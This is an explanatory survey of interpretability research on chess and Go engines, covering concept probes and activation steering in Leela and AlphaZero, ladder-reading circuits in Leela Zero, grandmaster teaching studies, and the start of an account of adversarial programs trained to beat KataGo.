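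In Leela, the early and middle layers favor moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. The later layers increasingly favor moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. Unlike a probe, this measure is based on the moves each layer favors, so it can't pick up information that the policy ignores. But a layer can score high on one of Stockfish's concepts without representing it. For example, a layer could score high on king safety because it favors moves that keep material, if those moves also happen to keep the king safe.

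Sandmann and colleagues then intervened. They calculated how a small change in each activation would affect the final policy's preference for a concept, and averaged this over positions from ordinary play. The result is a direction g, which they used to push the activations h:

h′ = h + α · (H / G) · g

H is the average size of the activations in that layer and G is the size of g, so an α of 0.5 changes the activations by half their average size.

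The best result came from pushing the network's activations at layer 13 away from the concept of the opponent's threats, with α at −0.5. The network then solved 92.4% of the general puzzles, up from 88.6%. It solved 519 puzzles that it had missed before, but missed 129 that it had solved. The same push recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, which had not been used to choose this setting. Pushes in random directions had much less effect.

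This is good causal evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the errors. However, the push also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, so there was no earlier solution to restore. A more aggressive network should solve more puzzles simply because winning moves in puzzles are often sacrifices or forcing moves. The 71.7% therefore probably overstates how many solutions were lost to caution. It would help to know how the same push affects the network's results in complete games.

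Leela's network is trained to match its search, not to solve puzzles, so Sandmann and colleagues ran the self-play search on the forgotten puzzles to check whether it shared the network's preference. It did not. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the correct move, so training on these positions would have taught the network to play it. They think such positions probably never came up in training. A general preference for safety would have worked well in the positions that did come up, and the network then applied it where it was wrong.

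The network learned from self-play to favor moves that people would also call safe, and that preference affects its choices. It also learned to consider a later move, as people do, but it may still not play the solution. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks but ran the causal tests on only one, and nobody appears to have repeated those tests on AlphaZero.

### Concepts in the search and in the network

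With enough search, the complete Leela engine solves the forgotten puzzles, because the values of the positions after a sacrifice outweigh the policy's low probability for it. But the search needs fewer visits if it uses the policy from layer 13 instead of the last layer. On puzzles that the network already solves, the last layer helps.

The complete program can thus act on a concept when its network alone does not. Lovering and colleagues saw the same difference during the training of a self-taught Hex program, which played the right moves in test positions before probes could find the concepts in its network.

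This order makes sense because the search can defend a bridge without a representation of one. If the opponent occupies one of the two linking cells, the program can find by search that its stones will be disconnected unless it takes the other cell, and so take it. A program that consistently defends its bridges may therefore have the concept in its network, or may be working out the answer each time.

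Lovering and colleagues also found that concepts for short-term planning in the Hex endgame were easiest to predict from the network's final layers, and concepts for long-term planning from the middle ones. AlphaZero's chess network shows a similar pattern for one concept, an immediate mate threat, whose probe score keeps rising into the last blocks. The final layers have to produce a move, so information about immediate wins and losses is most useful there. Long-term concepts may still influence the move after the middle layers have combined them with other information. But the Hex tests compare probes with play and don't alter the activations, so they can't show that the network used the information the probes found to choose its moves.

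## Human Go concepts in Go networks

The chess studies took most of their concept values from Stockfish's evaluation function. Go has no comparable standard, and terms such as "influence" or "good shape" are hard to turn into code. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, used people's written comments on Go games instead. They tested whether a network's activations for a position predict which Go terms appear in the comment on it.

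The test covered two networks, one trained to imitate human games and the other, ELF OpenGo, trained by self-play. If a network needs human games to learn the distinctions behind human Go terms, the probes should work much better on the one trained on human games.

### Probing with commentary

The comments come from the Go Teaching Ladder, where volunteers reviewed weaker players' games until 2016. Tomlin and colleagues used 9,524 games on the full-size board, with 458,182 comments. Half of the comments have 14 words or fewer. The researchers chose the 30 most frequent Go terms, and 60 ordinary words as controls. For each word, they fitted a yes/no probe to each layer, including the input, to predict whether the comment contains the word.

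The score is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. For the word atari, this is the chance that the probe ranks a random position whose comment mentions atari above a random position whose comment doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Tomlin and colleagues report the AUC of the best layer for each word.

| Term | Rough meaning | Imitation network | Self-play network |
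|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone that approaches a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki | Standard sequence of moves, usually in a corner | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Ko | Repeated capture and recapture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Influence | Long-range effect of stones | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Reading | Working out a coming sequence | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Atari | Threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Eye | Empty space that a group surrounds | 0.67 | 0.73 |
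| Overplay | Move that is too aggressive | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Alive | Safe from capture | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Territory | Empty space that a player controls | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Force | Make the opponent respond | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The Go terms were significantly easier to predict than the control words. But a high score for a single word is weak evidence of a specific concept, since the control word "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89. Tomlin and colleagues think this word tends to occur alongside certain Go concepts. Pincers and joseki also occur mainly in the opening, so a probe could do fairly well on them by detecting that the board is nearly empty.

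Low scores are also hard to interpret. Commentators often leave an atari or an eye unmentioned because both players can see it, and they discuss moves that nobody played. An AUC of 0.73 for "atari" therefore doesn't mean that the network misses a quarter of all ataris.

To avoid this noise, Tomlin and colleagues also wrote rules that detect four patterns on the board itself: eyes, walls (four or more stones in a row), cuts (moves that keep two enemy groups apart) and ladder moves. The average AUC for these patterns was 0.96 in the imitation network and 0.98 in the self-play network, compared with 0.68 and 0.70 for the 30 terms. Probes predicted the patterns best from early layers and the terms best from middle to late ones. In the self-play network, scores for the terms declined in the final layers, much as some concept scores do in AlphaZero's chess network.

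### With and without human games

The self-play network scored higher on 24 of the 30 terms, the imitation network scored higher on two, and they tied on four. The two networks' scores were strongly correlated across terms (0.97), so terms that were easy to predict from one were easy to predict from the other. The self-play network had never seen a human game, but it contained at least as much linearly available information about what human commentators would mention as the imitation network did.

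The networks differ in much more than their training data, so this doesn't show that self-play is the better training method. The imitation network learned from 228,000 games and reached 1 kyu, a good amateur level, while ELF OpenGo is superhuman. A stronger imitation network might have scored higher. ELF OpenGo's network also has more layers, so there are more chances for one of them to score high.

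The networks also receive different inputs. The imitation network receives the number of liberties each group has and the points where the ko rule forbids a move, while ELF OpenGo receives the preceding positions. Tomlin and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain the gaps for ko, atari and eye. This is plausible for ko, because the preceding positions show a capture and recapture directly, but less convincing for atari, because the imitation network scores lower despite having the more helpful input. Playing strength is another possible explanation, and the only one they offer for "overplay".

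These differences make it hard to say why ELF OpenGo is ahead, but they matter less to whether a network can acquire the information without human games. A more serious gap is that Tomlin and colleagues report no comparison between ELF OpenGo and an untrained copy, though they showed that the trained imitation network beats its untrained copy. ELF OpenGo's scores peak well after the input layer, which suggests that the network's processing helps, but some of the benefit could come from random combinations of the input.

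Researchers have compared self-taught networks with matched networks trained on human games, but only on moves, not on concepts. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* and trained a second network of the same design on human games. The second network predicted human moves better, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) found in *ELF OpenGo* that their network's agreement with professional players' moves leveled off at about 46% early in training, while the program kept getting stronger. A self-taught network can thus contain the information behind human terms and still often choose different moves from human players.

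### Why a ladder depends on distant stones

Ladder moves had by far the lowest scores of the four patterns in both networks, even though the rule that Tomlin and colleagues used covers only the easy part of a ladder. The rule marks a point if it is a group's last liberty and a stone there would give the group exactly two liberties, whether or not the group eventually escapes.

In the ladder described earlier, White extends from D4 to D5, and every two White moves then take the group one column to the right and one row up. On an otherwise empty board, the chase continues to the upper right corner, where White plays S19 and Black captures the whole group by playing T19. The capture is the 58th move, counting D5 as the first. This is close to the figure of about 60 moves for reading a ladder that the forum user xela gives in *How LZ reads out ladders*.

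If White also has a stone on Q16, near the far corner, the first 44 moves are the same. On the 45th, White plays P16, which connects the group to the stone on Q16 and gives it three liberties (P17, Q17 and R16). Black can no longer put the group in atari with one move, and the black stones along the ladder have many weaknesses. A stone like the one on Q16 is called a ladder breaker. A white stone on D16 instead would make no difference, because the ladder never comes near it.

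The two boards are identical around D4, so a program can't choose correctly there by recognizing a local pattern. It could search the line, but each pass of the search adds only one position, so at least 45 passes must follow this line before the stone on Q16 matters. If the network evaluates positions in the line wrongly, the search may explore other moves first. Without search, the network itself has to carry the information across the board. A residual block with two convolutions carries it at most two points, so getting from Q16 to D5 takes six blocks. ELF OpenGo's network has 20, so distance alone doesn't prevent it from choosing correctly.

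### The order in which self-play programs learn Go

Silver and colleagues illustrate AlphaGo Zero's progress with games from a three-day training run. After three hours, it focused on capturing stones, like a human beginner. After 19 hours, its play showed the basics of life and death, influence and territory, and after 70 hours it played a balanced game with several battles and a complicated ko fight. It also discovered joseki that professionals use, but later preferred variations that were new to them.

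Up to this point the order resembles a person's progress, but ladders are an exception. According to the paper, AlphaGo Zero understood them only "much later in training", although they are among the first things people learn. Silver and colleagues give no measurements for this, and the three sample games are illustrations rather than a test.

Tian and colleagues measured ladder mistakes in ELF OpenGo using 100 games with ladders that an early version had played on a public server. They extracted the decisive position from each game, added rotated and mirrored copies, and counted how often later checkpoints chose the mistaken move. The error rate fell while the learning rate (the size of the training steps) stayed constant, rose after each cut, and then fell again, but it never reached zero. Raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 passes per move reduced the mistakes but did not eliminate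 them.

A program can evidently be superhuman overall without fully mastering ladders, a beginner's tactic. The early version beat four of the world's top 30 professionals 20–0. Its own evaluations dropped suddenly in some of those games, partly because it mishandled ladders, but the professionals could not keep the advantage.

Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks are poorly suited to ladders and memorize particular situations instead. The training data may add to the problem, because players who can see how a ladder will end rarely play it out. A program therefore produces fewer examples of ladders as it gets better at them. People can learn the rule from a teacher and then follow the forced moves one by one. They may therefore learn ladders early as much because of how Go is taught as because the idea is simple.

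Tian and colleagues also expected the program to learn the endgame first and the opening last, because results are clearest near the end of a game and reach earlier positions through the search. To test this, they compared the network's preferred moves with those of the early version and of professionals. Moves 61–120 and 121–180 improved at almost the same rate, and only the first 60 lagged. Part of that lag came from a temporary training problem, so the evidence that the program learned from the endgame backward is weak.

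### How Leela Zero reads ladders

Haoxing Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, looked for the parts of a network that compute whether a ladder works. Du chose Leela Zero, an open-source replication of AlphaGo Zero, rather than KataGo because KataGo's network receives the outcome of ladders as an input. Leela Zero's network has 40 residual blocks with 256 channels each, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. Du studied the network without search.

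The test used 50 pairs of generated boards with a ladder in progress and Black, the attacker, to move. The boards in a pair were identical except that one had a ladder breaker. Without the breaker, the average log probability of the move that continues the ladder was −0.925, which corresponds to a probability of 39.7%. With it, the average was −3.375, or 3.4%, so the network takes the distant stone into account.

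To find out where, Du patched activations from the board with a breaker into the run without one, as Jenner and colleagues did in chess, and measured

effect = (patched − without breaker) / (with breaker − without breaker)

where all three quantities are log probabilities of the ladder move. An effect of 0% means that the replacement changed nothing, and 100% means that the network responded as if the breaker were there.

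Replacing channel 118 alone in the first five blocks had an effect of 79.9%, which lowers the probability from 39.7% to about 5.6% (log probability from −0.925 to about −2.88). The replacement covers only 1,805 numbers, and the next most influential channel had an effect of 15.7%. The boards differ by one stone, so the new activations can add only information about that stone. In one example, information about the breaker needs at least four blocks to reach the ladder, and channel 118 clearly distinguishes the two boards by about that point, so the network seems to detect the breaker almost as early as its design allows.

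Du could not fully explain how the channel gets this information. A set of 154 channels spread over the first four blocks accounted for only about 40% of the channel's effect. After the fifth block, the calculation spreads across much of the network.

When Du moved a black stone so that there was no ladder, the network's preferred moves changed completely, but channel 118's activations stayed nearly the same. The channel therefore doesn't detect ladders themselves. It seems to record that a defending stone lies in a certain diagonal direction, and other parts of the network must determine whether that matters. It applies to ladders running from the upper right to the lower left. Two of Du's collaborators found similar channels for the other three directions, so the network learned four versions of what a person would regard as one idea.

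One channel handles breakers in different places, which is evidence against pure memorization, but these results don't show that the network learned a general rule like the one people use. Leela Zero was much less accurate on ladders whose starting sequence was shorter or longer than the two lengths in the test set. Du suspects that longer sequences are too rare in the training games.

### Liberties, territory and liveness

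Go networks seem to have similar gaps in counting liberties. In a comment on Du's post, KataGo's author cites positions in which Leela Zero misses that a large group is in atari, and concludes that such networks learn many overlapping shortcuts rather than a correct general procedure. He also expects them to track something closer to what strong players call fighting liberties, the number of moves the opponent would actually need to capture a group. If the opponent has to make a preparatory move before filling the last two liberties, the group has three fighting liberties. A network that tracks fighting liberties could therefore score poorly on a probe for the literal count, even though its concept is more useful.

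In *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026) tested how well LoGos, a language model that plays Go, recognizes atari after further training on the comments that Tomlin and colleagues had collected. They built 1,000 pairs of positions that differ in the location of one stone, so that a certain move gives atari in only one of the two. The model classified both positions correctly in only 14.6% of pairs, and called the move atari in both positions in 58.1%. Its accuracy at recognizing real ataris fell from 69.8% for groups of two stones to 58.0% for groups of five or more.

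LoGos's failures show that training on human Go terms doesn't guarantee a grasp of the board relationships those terms describe. Because LoGos learned from human material, its failures don't show what self-play produces. Tomlin and colleagues did not test their probes on such pairs, and a probe that had only learned to associate "atari" with crowded fighting would probably fail on them.

Some evidence suggests that a network can learn to represent territory without being trained to predict it. KataGo's author reports, in the same comment, that an earlier network of his developed activations that looked like a map of who would own each area. That network was trained only to predict human moves, so it doesn't show whether self-play alone would produce such a map. Finding one in KataGo would be weak evidence, because KataGo is trained to predict ownership. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity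 in the Game of Go* (2026) obtained ownership estimates from Leela Zero, which has no ownership output, by having it finish a game 200 times from the same position and averaging the results at each point. These estimates come from how Leela Zero plays the game out, so they don't show whether its network represents ownership.

Most other recent work also tests Go programs without examining their internals, apart from studies of KataGo's activations on ring-shaped groups. Husna and Müller (2025) compare KataGo with perfect play in endgame puzzles. For liveness, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) proposes using exact solutions as a standard for interpreting AlphaZero-like programs. Probes fitted to a solver's answers would be a much better test of liveness than probes fitted to the words "alive" and "life" in commentary, because commentators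 seldom mention that a group is safe when it is obvious.

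## Chess concepts AlphaZero had that grandmasters did not

Researchers use probes to compare AlphaZero with what people already know. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) instead looked for chess concepts that people did not yet have, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

Schut and colleagues write H for what humans know and M for what the machine knows. The overlap, M∩H, contains ideas such as material and king safety, which McGrath and colleagues had already found in AlphaZero. H−M is what only humans know, and M−H is what only the machine knows. Schut and colleagues' example of M−H is AlphaGo's 37th move in its second Go game against Lee Sedol, which surprised both Lee and the commentators. They count new ways of reasoning with familiar ideas as part of M−H, but not strength that comes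 purely from calculating more.

### Finding candidate concepts

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning something useful with everything irrelevant removed. They represent it, like a probe, as a vector with one weight for each activation. Nobody can label positions for an unknown concept, so they used AlphaZero's search. When the search chooses one line of play over another, they assume that a concept explains the choice. The chosen line may increase a concept such as piece activity, or avoid increasing one such as the loss of a piece. The choice between two equally good lines may be arbitrary, so they used only rejected lines with a clearly lower value or visit count.

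For a concept that the chosen line increases, they solve

minimize Σ |vᵢ| such that v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t, j) for all t and j

Here z⁺(t) is the list of activations after t half-moves of the chosen line, and z⁻(t, j) is the list at the same depth of a rejected line that branches off at step j. At every step, the weighted sum of activations must be at least as high in the chosen line as in the rejected one. The method picks the vector with the smallest total weight that meets this condition. As with the L1 penalty on probes, this sets most weights to zero. For a concept that the chosen line avoids, the inequality is reversed.

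A vector of zeros satisfies every condition of the problem as printed, so the actual computation must require some margin. Suppose the margin is 1 and there are three activations. After one half-move, they are (2, 1, 0) in the chosen line and (2, 0, 0) in the rejected one. After two, they are (3, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 1). The vector (1, 0, 0) fails because the first activation is the same in both lines after one half-move. Both (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) work, and the method picks (0, 1, 0) because its weights have a smaller sum.

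Finding such a vector proves very little by itself, because with 16,384 weights and only a few conditions, some vector will almost always fit. Schut and colleagues expect many of their vectors to apply to a single position or to represent known concepts. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, tried to separate chosen from rejected lines across many positions in Leela Chess Zero. A linear probe did only slightly better than guessing, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.54 to 0.58, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. The features Poupart singled out as interpretable resembled familiar ideas, such as king protection and rook threats.

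The method works for concepts that people can label. The 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* reports that vectors from layer 19 satisfied their conditions on new examples 99% of the time for the presence of a particular piece, 92% for strategic themes and 76% for Stockfish's concepts. Of these, the strategic vectors helped the network solve puzzles with matching themes when the researchers strengthened them.

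### Filtering the candidates

To find positions likely to involve advanced ideas, Schut and colleagues compared the final network with an earlier version, saved at 512,000 training steps, that was 75 Elo points weaker. They had AlphaZero play 1,308 games from a range of standard openings and kept the 3,974 positions in which the two policies chose different moves. AlphaZero learned its choices in these positions late in training, when it was already very strong. But an idea that a program learns late may already be familiar to people, as ladders were in Go.

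The next filter tests whether another network can learn the concept. For each vector, the researchers looked for more positions, called prototypes, in which it separates the chosen line from a rejected one. The student was the latest checkpoint that preferred the same move as the final network in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to reproduce the final network's policy on some prototypes and tested it on the others.

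Students trained on prototypes improved much faster than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. In the examples shown, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes brought a student to a level that had taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. However, the students trained on prototypes also did better on random positions than the students trained on random positions. The prototypes therefore seem to be good training material in general, and only part of the gain is specific to the concept.

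This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. Schut and colleagues attribute the figure to the 20% rule, so most of these concepts apparently failed because no otherwise suitable checkpoint lacked them, rather than because a student was trained on them and did not learn them.

The last filter compares each vector with human games. The researchers took the main directions in which the network's activations vary over positions from grandmaster games, h₁ to hₖ, and the corresponding directions for AlphaZero's games, a₁ to aₖ. They then measured how well each set can reproduce the vector:

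novelty = min ‖v − Σ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢaᵢ‖²

The coefficients β and γ minimize each error. For example, with v = (3, 4), a single human direction (1, 0) and a single AlphaZero direction (0, 1), the errors are 16 and 9, so the novelty score is 16 − 9 = 7. A concept passed if its score was positive for every number of directions k tested.

The novelty test removed 27.1% of the candidates that survived the teaching stage. Of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would survive the teaching stage and 17 or 18 would survive both. The novelty test is fairly lenient, because any positive score is enough. The vectors also come from AlphaZero's games, so one would expect AlphaZero's directions to fit them slightly better even if the ideas were familiar.

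### What the rank comparison can show

Schut and colleagues chose which layers of AlphaZero's network to search by comparing ranks. The rank of a table of activations is the number of independent directions in which its rows vary. Two activations that always have the same value, for example, together add only one direction. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmaster games through the network.

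| Positions from | Input | Layer 19 (last before the heads) | Layer 23 (policy head) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 6,771 |
| Grandmaster games | 730 | 7,857 | 6,544 |
| Highest possible rank | 7,616 | 16,384 | 16,384 |

In layer 19, AlphaZero's games cover 412 more directions than the grandmasters' games, or about 5% more. Schut and colleagues treat this number, the rank, as an informal proxy for the number of concepts and conclude that AlphaZero's games may contain concepts that human games lack. They consider greater variety in the positions an unlikely explanation, because AlphaZero's games have a slightly lower rank at the input.

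The comparison shows that the network's activations vary in more directions on AlphaZero's games than on this sample of human games, but a direction need not correspond to a concept. One unusual position can raise the rank by one, and rank doesn't measure how large a variation is or whether it affects the choice of move. The input rank is also a crude measure of variety, because two sets of games can use the same squares and pieces in very different combinations. Another possible explanation is that the network's activations distinguish more finely between positions like those it trained on, which came from self-play. The rank difference was a reasonable guide to where to look for new concepts, but the evidence that they are new has to come from examining the concepts themselves.

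### The test with four grandmasters

The preprint thanks Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave for taking part, but the results are anonymous. Each player received puzzles for three or four concepts and worked at home in three phases:

1. Two hours to solve four puzzles for each concept.
2. One hour to study the same puzzles together with the main lines from AlphaZero's search.
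3. Two hours to solve four new puzzles for each concept.

A player with twelve puzzles therefore had about ten minutes for each. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's notes gave the wrong reasons for it. Nobody told the players which puzzles belonged together or what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 | Gain in puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
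| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 1 |

The published version gives the last score as 7 of 15, but 7 of 16 matches both the preprint's 44% and the reported gain of six percentage points. Altogether, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's lines and 24 of 52 afterwards.

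All four grandmasters improved, although the fourth solved only one more puzzle. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts tested, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If each of the ten that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, eight or more would have risen about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small because the usual formula gives at least 0.32 for this mixture of gains and losses. The improvement is probably not pure chance, but it is less certain than the published standard error implies.

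It is also unclear what caused the improvement. No control group of grandmasters solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's lines, or after studying lines unrelated to the concepts. The study included the second kind of control only for the student networks. After an hour with AlphaZero's solutions, a strong player may simply expect the answer to be a quiet, surprising move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think players at this level already look for such moves and are harder to influence in this way.

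The first and third phases also used different puzzles. Random assignment prevents a systematic bias, but with only four puzzles per concept in each phase, one set can easily be harder than the other. Repeating the same puzzles would have tested memory, so a better design would give half the players the two sets in the opposite order.

Finally, the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero, which is not quite the same as good play. The researchers did not require AlphaZero's move to be clearly better than the alternatives, because that would have left mostly tactical puzzles. In one drawn endgame, AlphaZero moved its rook to d1 although many other moves also held the draw, which the preprint presents as a failure of the selection method. The marking could also hide learning, because players in the third phase often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another one, and received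 no credit.

### One concept learned and one missed

In one puzzle from the first phase, a grandmaster developed White's bishop with 9. Be3, a natural move towards the center. AlphaZero played 9. Bg5 instead. If Black attacks the bishop with 9… h6, it retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster had chosen. Each side has spent one extra move, and the only difference is that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

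That difference matters in a line where Black castles after the bishop's retreat. White's knight captures a knight on d4, Black retakes with a pawn, and White's queen captures the pawn. Black's other knight then moves to g4, which opens an attack on the queen from the bishop behind it. White captures the knight instead of saving the queen, then takes the bishop that captured the queen. In total, White loses a queen and a knight (12 points) and gains two knights, a bishop and a pawn (10 points). White has no immediate checkmate or other quick reward and continues to develop. According to Schut and colleagues, White is still better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable. The same sacrifice loses if the pawn is still on h7.

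The main line of AlphaZero's search avoids the sacrifice and gives White only a slight advantage. The sacrifice is still part of what makes 9. Bg5 stronger than 9. Be3. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called the move clever and noted that the pawn on h6 would also help White open lines with a later pawn advance.

Another puzzle for the same concept begins with 21. Qd2, a quiet queen move that prepares to push the b-pawn even though White's king stands behind it on b1. The grandmaster described this plan as "not natural". The player solved none of the concept's four puzzles in the first phase and two of the four new ones in the third.

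It is hard to say what the two positions have in common. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical weaknesses to improve one's pieces and restrict the opponent's, and admit that the connection may not be obvious. They also fitted a graph that links two concepts when the presence of one in a position helps to predict the other. The graph links this concept to space and to recapturing pieces, but it contains 29% of all possible links, so these links are weak evidence of what makes the concept distinctive.

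Another concept involved playing for space while behind in material. In the first phase, a grandmaster correctly chose 33. g4, which advances a pawn in front of White's king, but missed the queen move to g2 that was part of AlphaZero's plan. In the third phase, the grandmaster considered the best move, 18. a4, but rejected it. The plan was to push the pawn on to a5 and a6 to weaken Black's pawns, while keeping White's king in the center instead of castling.

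The preprint concludes that the player did not learn the concept because AlphaZero put space and active pieces first, whereas people try to bring the king to safety as soon as possible. This fits the position, but the grandmaster's stated reason for rejecting 18. a4 was that Black could reply with the rook move 18… Rc5 and try to keep the extra material. In AlphaZero's analysis, the rook is badly placed there. The disagreement may have been as much about material, or about how one particular line would turn out, as about king safety.

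### Different weights for familiar ideas

AlphaZero surprised the grandmasters mostly by how it combined old ideas, such as provoking a pawn move, sacrificing a queen and gaining space, or by when it put one ahead of another. In several puzzles it gave less weight to material and more to space and active pieces than a person would. It also switched readily from one side of the board to the other. In one position, White's queen and rooks were aimed at Black's king, and most players would have continued the attack by capturing on h5. AlphaZero instead retreated the queen to c1 to regroup on the other side, which its search rated as the only way to keep an advantage.

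The preprint suggests that human players learn rules of thumb, such as controlling the center, developing the pieces and castling early, that narrow the moves they consider. AlphaZero started without these rules and had to learn from its own games when each idea matters. This agrees with the earlier evidence that its network represents king safety and gives it weight, though other considerations may outweigh king safety for AlphaZero where they would not for a person.

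Some differences reflect different aims rather than better knowledge. AlphaZero trained against an equally strong opponent, with no reward for winning quickly or for setting problems that a person might get wrong. In a drawn queen endgame, it played 58… g4, which forced the draw at once. The grandmaster called this "practically definitely a wrong move", because Black could have played on without risk and waited for White to make a mistake, so a player who copied AlphaZero here would score worse against people.

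Other differences come from calculation. In one puzzle, AlphaZero kept the queens on the board with 31. Qa1, allowing a dangerous-looking attack on its king, because its search had found a tactical defense. The grandmaster said the move would have been worrying to play. Barthelemy (2025) similarly argues in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* that engine evaluations often depend on a precise sequence of best moves that most players could not find. Schut and colleagues meant to exclude such advantages from M−H, since they help the program but are of little use to a person. In practice, calculation is hard to separate from concepts because the prototypes come from AlphaZero's search.

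Whether these concepts are new therefore depends partly on how "new" is defined. Schut and colleagues argue that any description in words will make a new concept sound like old ones, since the words already have meanings. That is a fair point, but it makes the claim of novelty hard to test. The better-supported conclusion is that AlphaZero found moves that some of the world's best players failed to find in about ten minutes, and that its examples may have helped them find similar moves.

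### Testing whether an explanation generalizes

In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) developed a way to test verbal descriptions. They asked language models to explain why an engine rates one move above another. Each explanation had to be a motif, a short program that returns true or false for any position. A good motif should be true in positions that follow from the better move and false in those that follow from the weaker one.

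Finding a motif that separates the two sets of positions is too easy, because the sets also differ in irrelevant ways. Press and Golubev therefore added "nearby negatives", positions reached by playing the better move but then losing the advantage through a later mistake. In one example, the motif "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the first two sets perfectly, but it was also true in the nearby negatives, so it could not explain the advantage.

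The test used 100 positions from master games, and Stockfish 18 supplied the continuations. For each position, the language model saw four good and four bad outcomes. Its motifs were then tested on 24 new positions: eight good, eight bad and eight nearby negatives. The score is the lowest of the accuracies on these three groups, so a motif that is always true scores zero. Eight language models averaged between 3.1% and 17.3% when asked directly.

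Press and Golubev's own method, BinProp, builds a library of general motifs. A language model proposes 100 motifs one at a time, and a program checks each on 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions. "Ahead in material", for example, is true in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. BinProp keeps the motifs that are more common in winning positions and don't overlap too much with others. To explain a move, it picks up to three motifs that fit the examples. BinProp raised the averages to between 17.4% and 29.6%.

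These scores are still low. A rule that answered at random for each position would average about 35% on this measure. Real motifs can do worse because positions from the same line are similar, so a motif tends to be right or wrong about a whole group at once. The scores are low partly because choosing the right motif is difficult. When Press and Golubev used the test answers to pick the best of the motifs that the eight models had selected, the average rose to 66%. Using the answers inflates that figure, but the result suggests that familiar ideas can explain more of an engine's preferences than the ordinary scores imply.

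The method also worked in Go, with KataGo as the evaluator. The best average was 31.4%. The motifs included estimates of territory from nearby stones and counts of stones in groups with only one or two liberties. Human judgments in chess were less decisive. Fifteen titled players preferred BinProp's explanations to the direct ones in 59.9% of 232 choices, but the 95% confidence interval of 48.5% to 70.9% includes 50%, which would mean no preference.

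Press and Golubev do not examine a network's activations, and they say that their score does not measure whether a motif matches the engine's internal reasoning. Because their language models learned from human writing, the method is likely to describe engine moves in largely human terms even if the engine uses something else. Schut and colleagues started from the network's activations and ended with examples that have no agreed description. Nobody appears to have combined the two approaches by writing a motif for one of AlphaZero's concepts and testing it on nearby negatives.

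Press and Golubev applied their library to AlphaGo's move 37. They compared it with KataGo's three highest-ranked alternatives, followed each move for eight half-moves, and found three motifs already in the library that were true only after move 37. So even the standard example of machine-only knowledge can be partly described in general terms. But almost any two positions will differ on some motif in a large library, and a few matches on single lines of play don't establish why the move was good.

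## How trained adversaries beat KataGo

AlphaZero found strong moves that grandmasters overlooked. KataGo also plays far better than any person, but it misjudges ring-shaped, or cyclic, groups that amateurs judge correctly. Wang and colleagues did not know about this weakness when they began. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat one fixed version of KataGo, the victim, and then studied how the adversary won.

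Self-play is unlikely to expose such an error because both players share it. An opponent trained separately may not share it and can then exploit it.

### Training against a frozen opponent

The adversary can only place stones or pass, like any other player. During training it could run KataGo's network on any position, but it had no access to the network's parameters, which never changed. Anyone with a copy of KataGo could set up the same attack.

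The adversary's network has six blocks, compared with 40 in the strongest victim, and started from random parameters. Wang and colleagues used KataGo's training method, except that every game was against the victim. They trained the network only on positions in which the adversary was to move, because otherwise it would also have learned to imitate KataGo.

They also changed the tree search. Ordinary search uses one network for both players and looks for the opponent's best reply. The adversary's search draws KataGo's replies at random from KataGo's own policy and applies the usual formula only to the adversary's moves. Suppose a trap has a value of 0.8 for the adversary if KataGo makes the natural reply, and −0.9 if KataGo finds the refutation. Ordinary search would converge on the refutation and rate the trap at about −0.9. If KataGo's policy gives the natural reply a probability of 90%,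 the modified search rates the trap at 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−0.9), or 0.63, and the adversary plays it.

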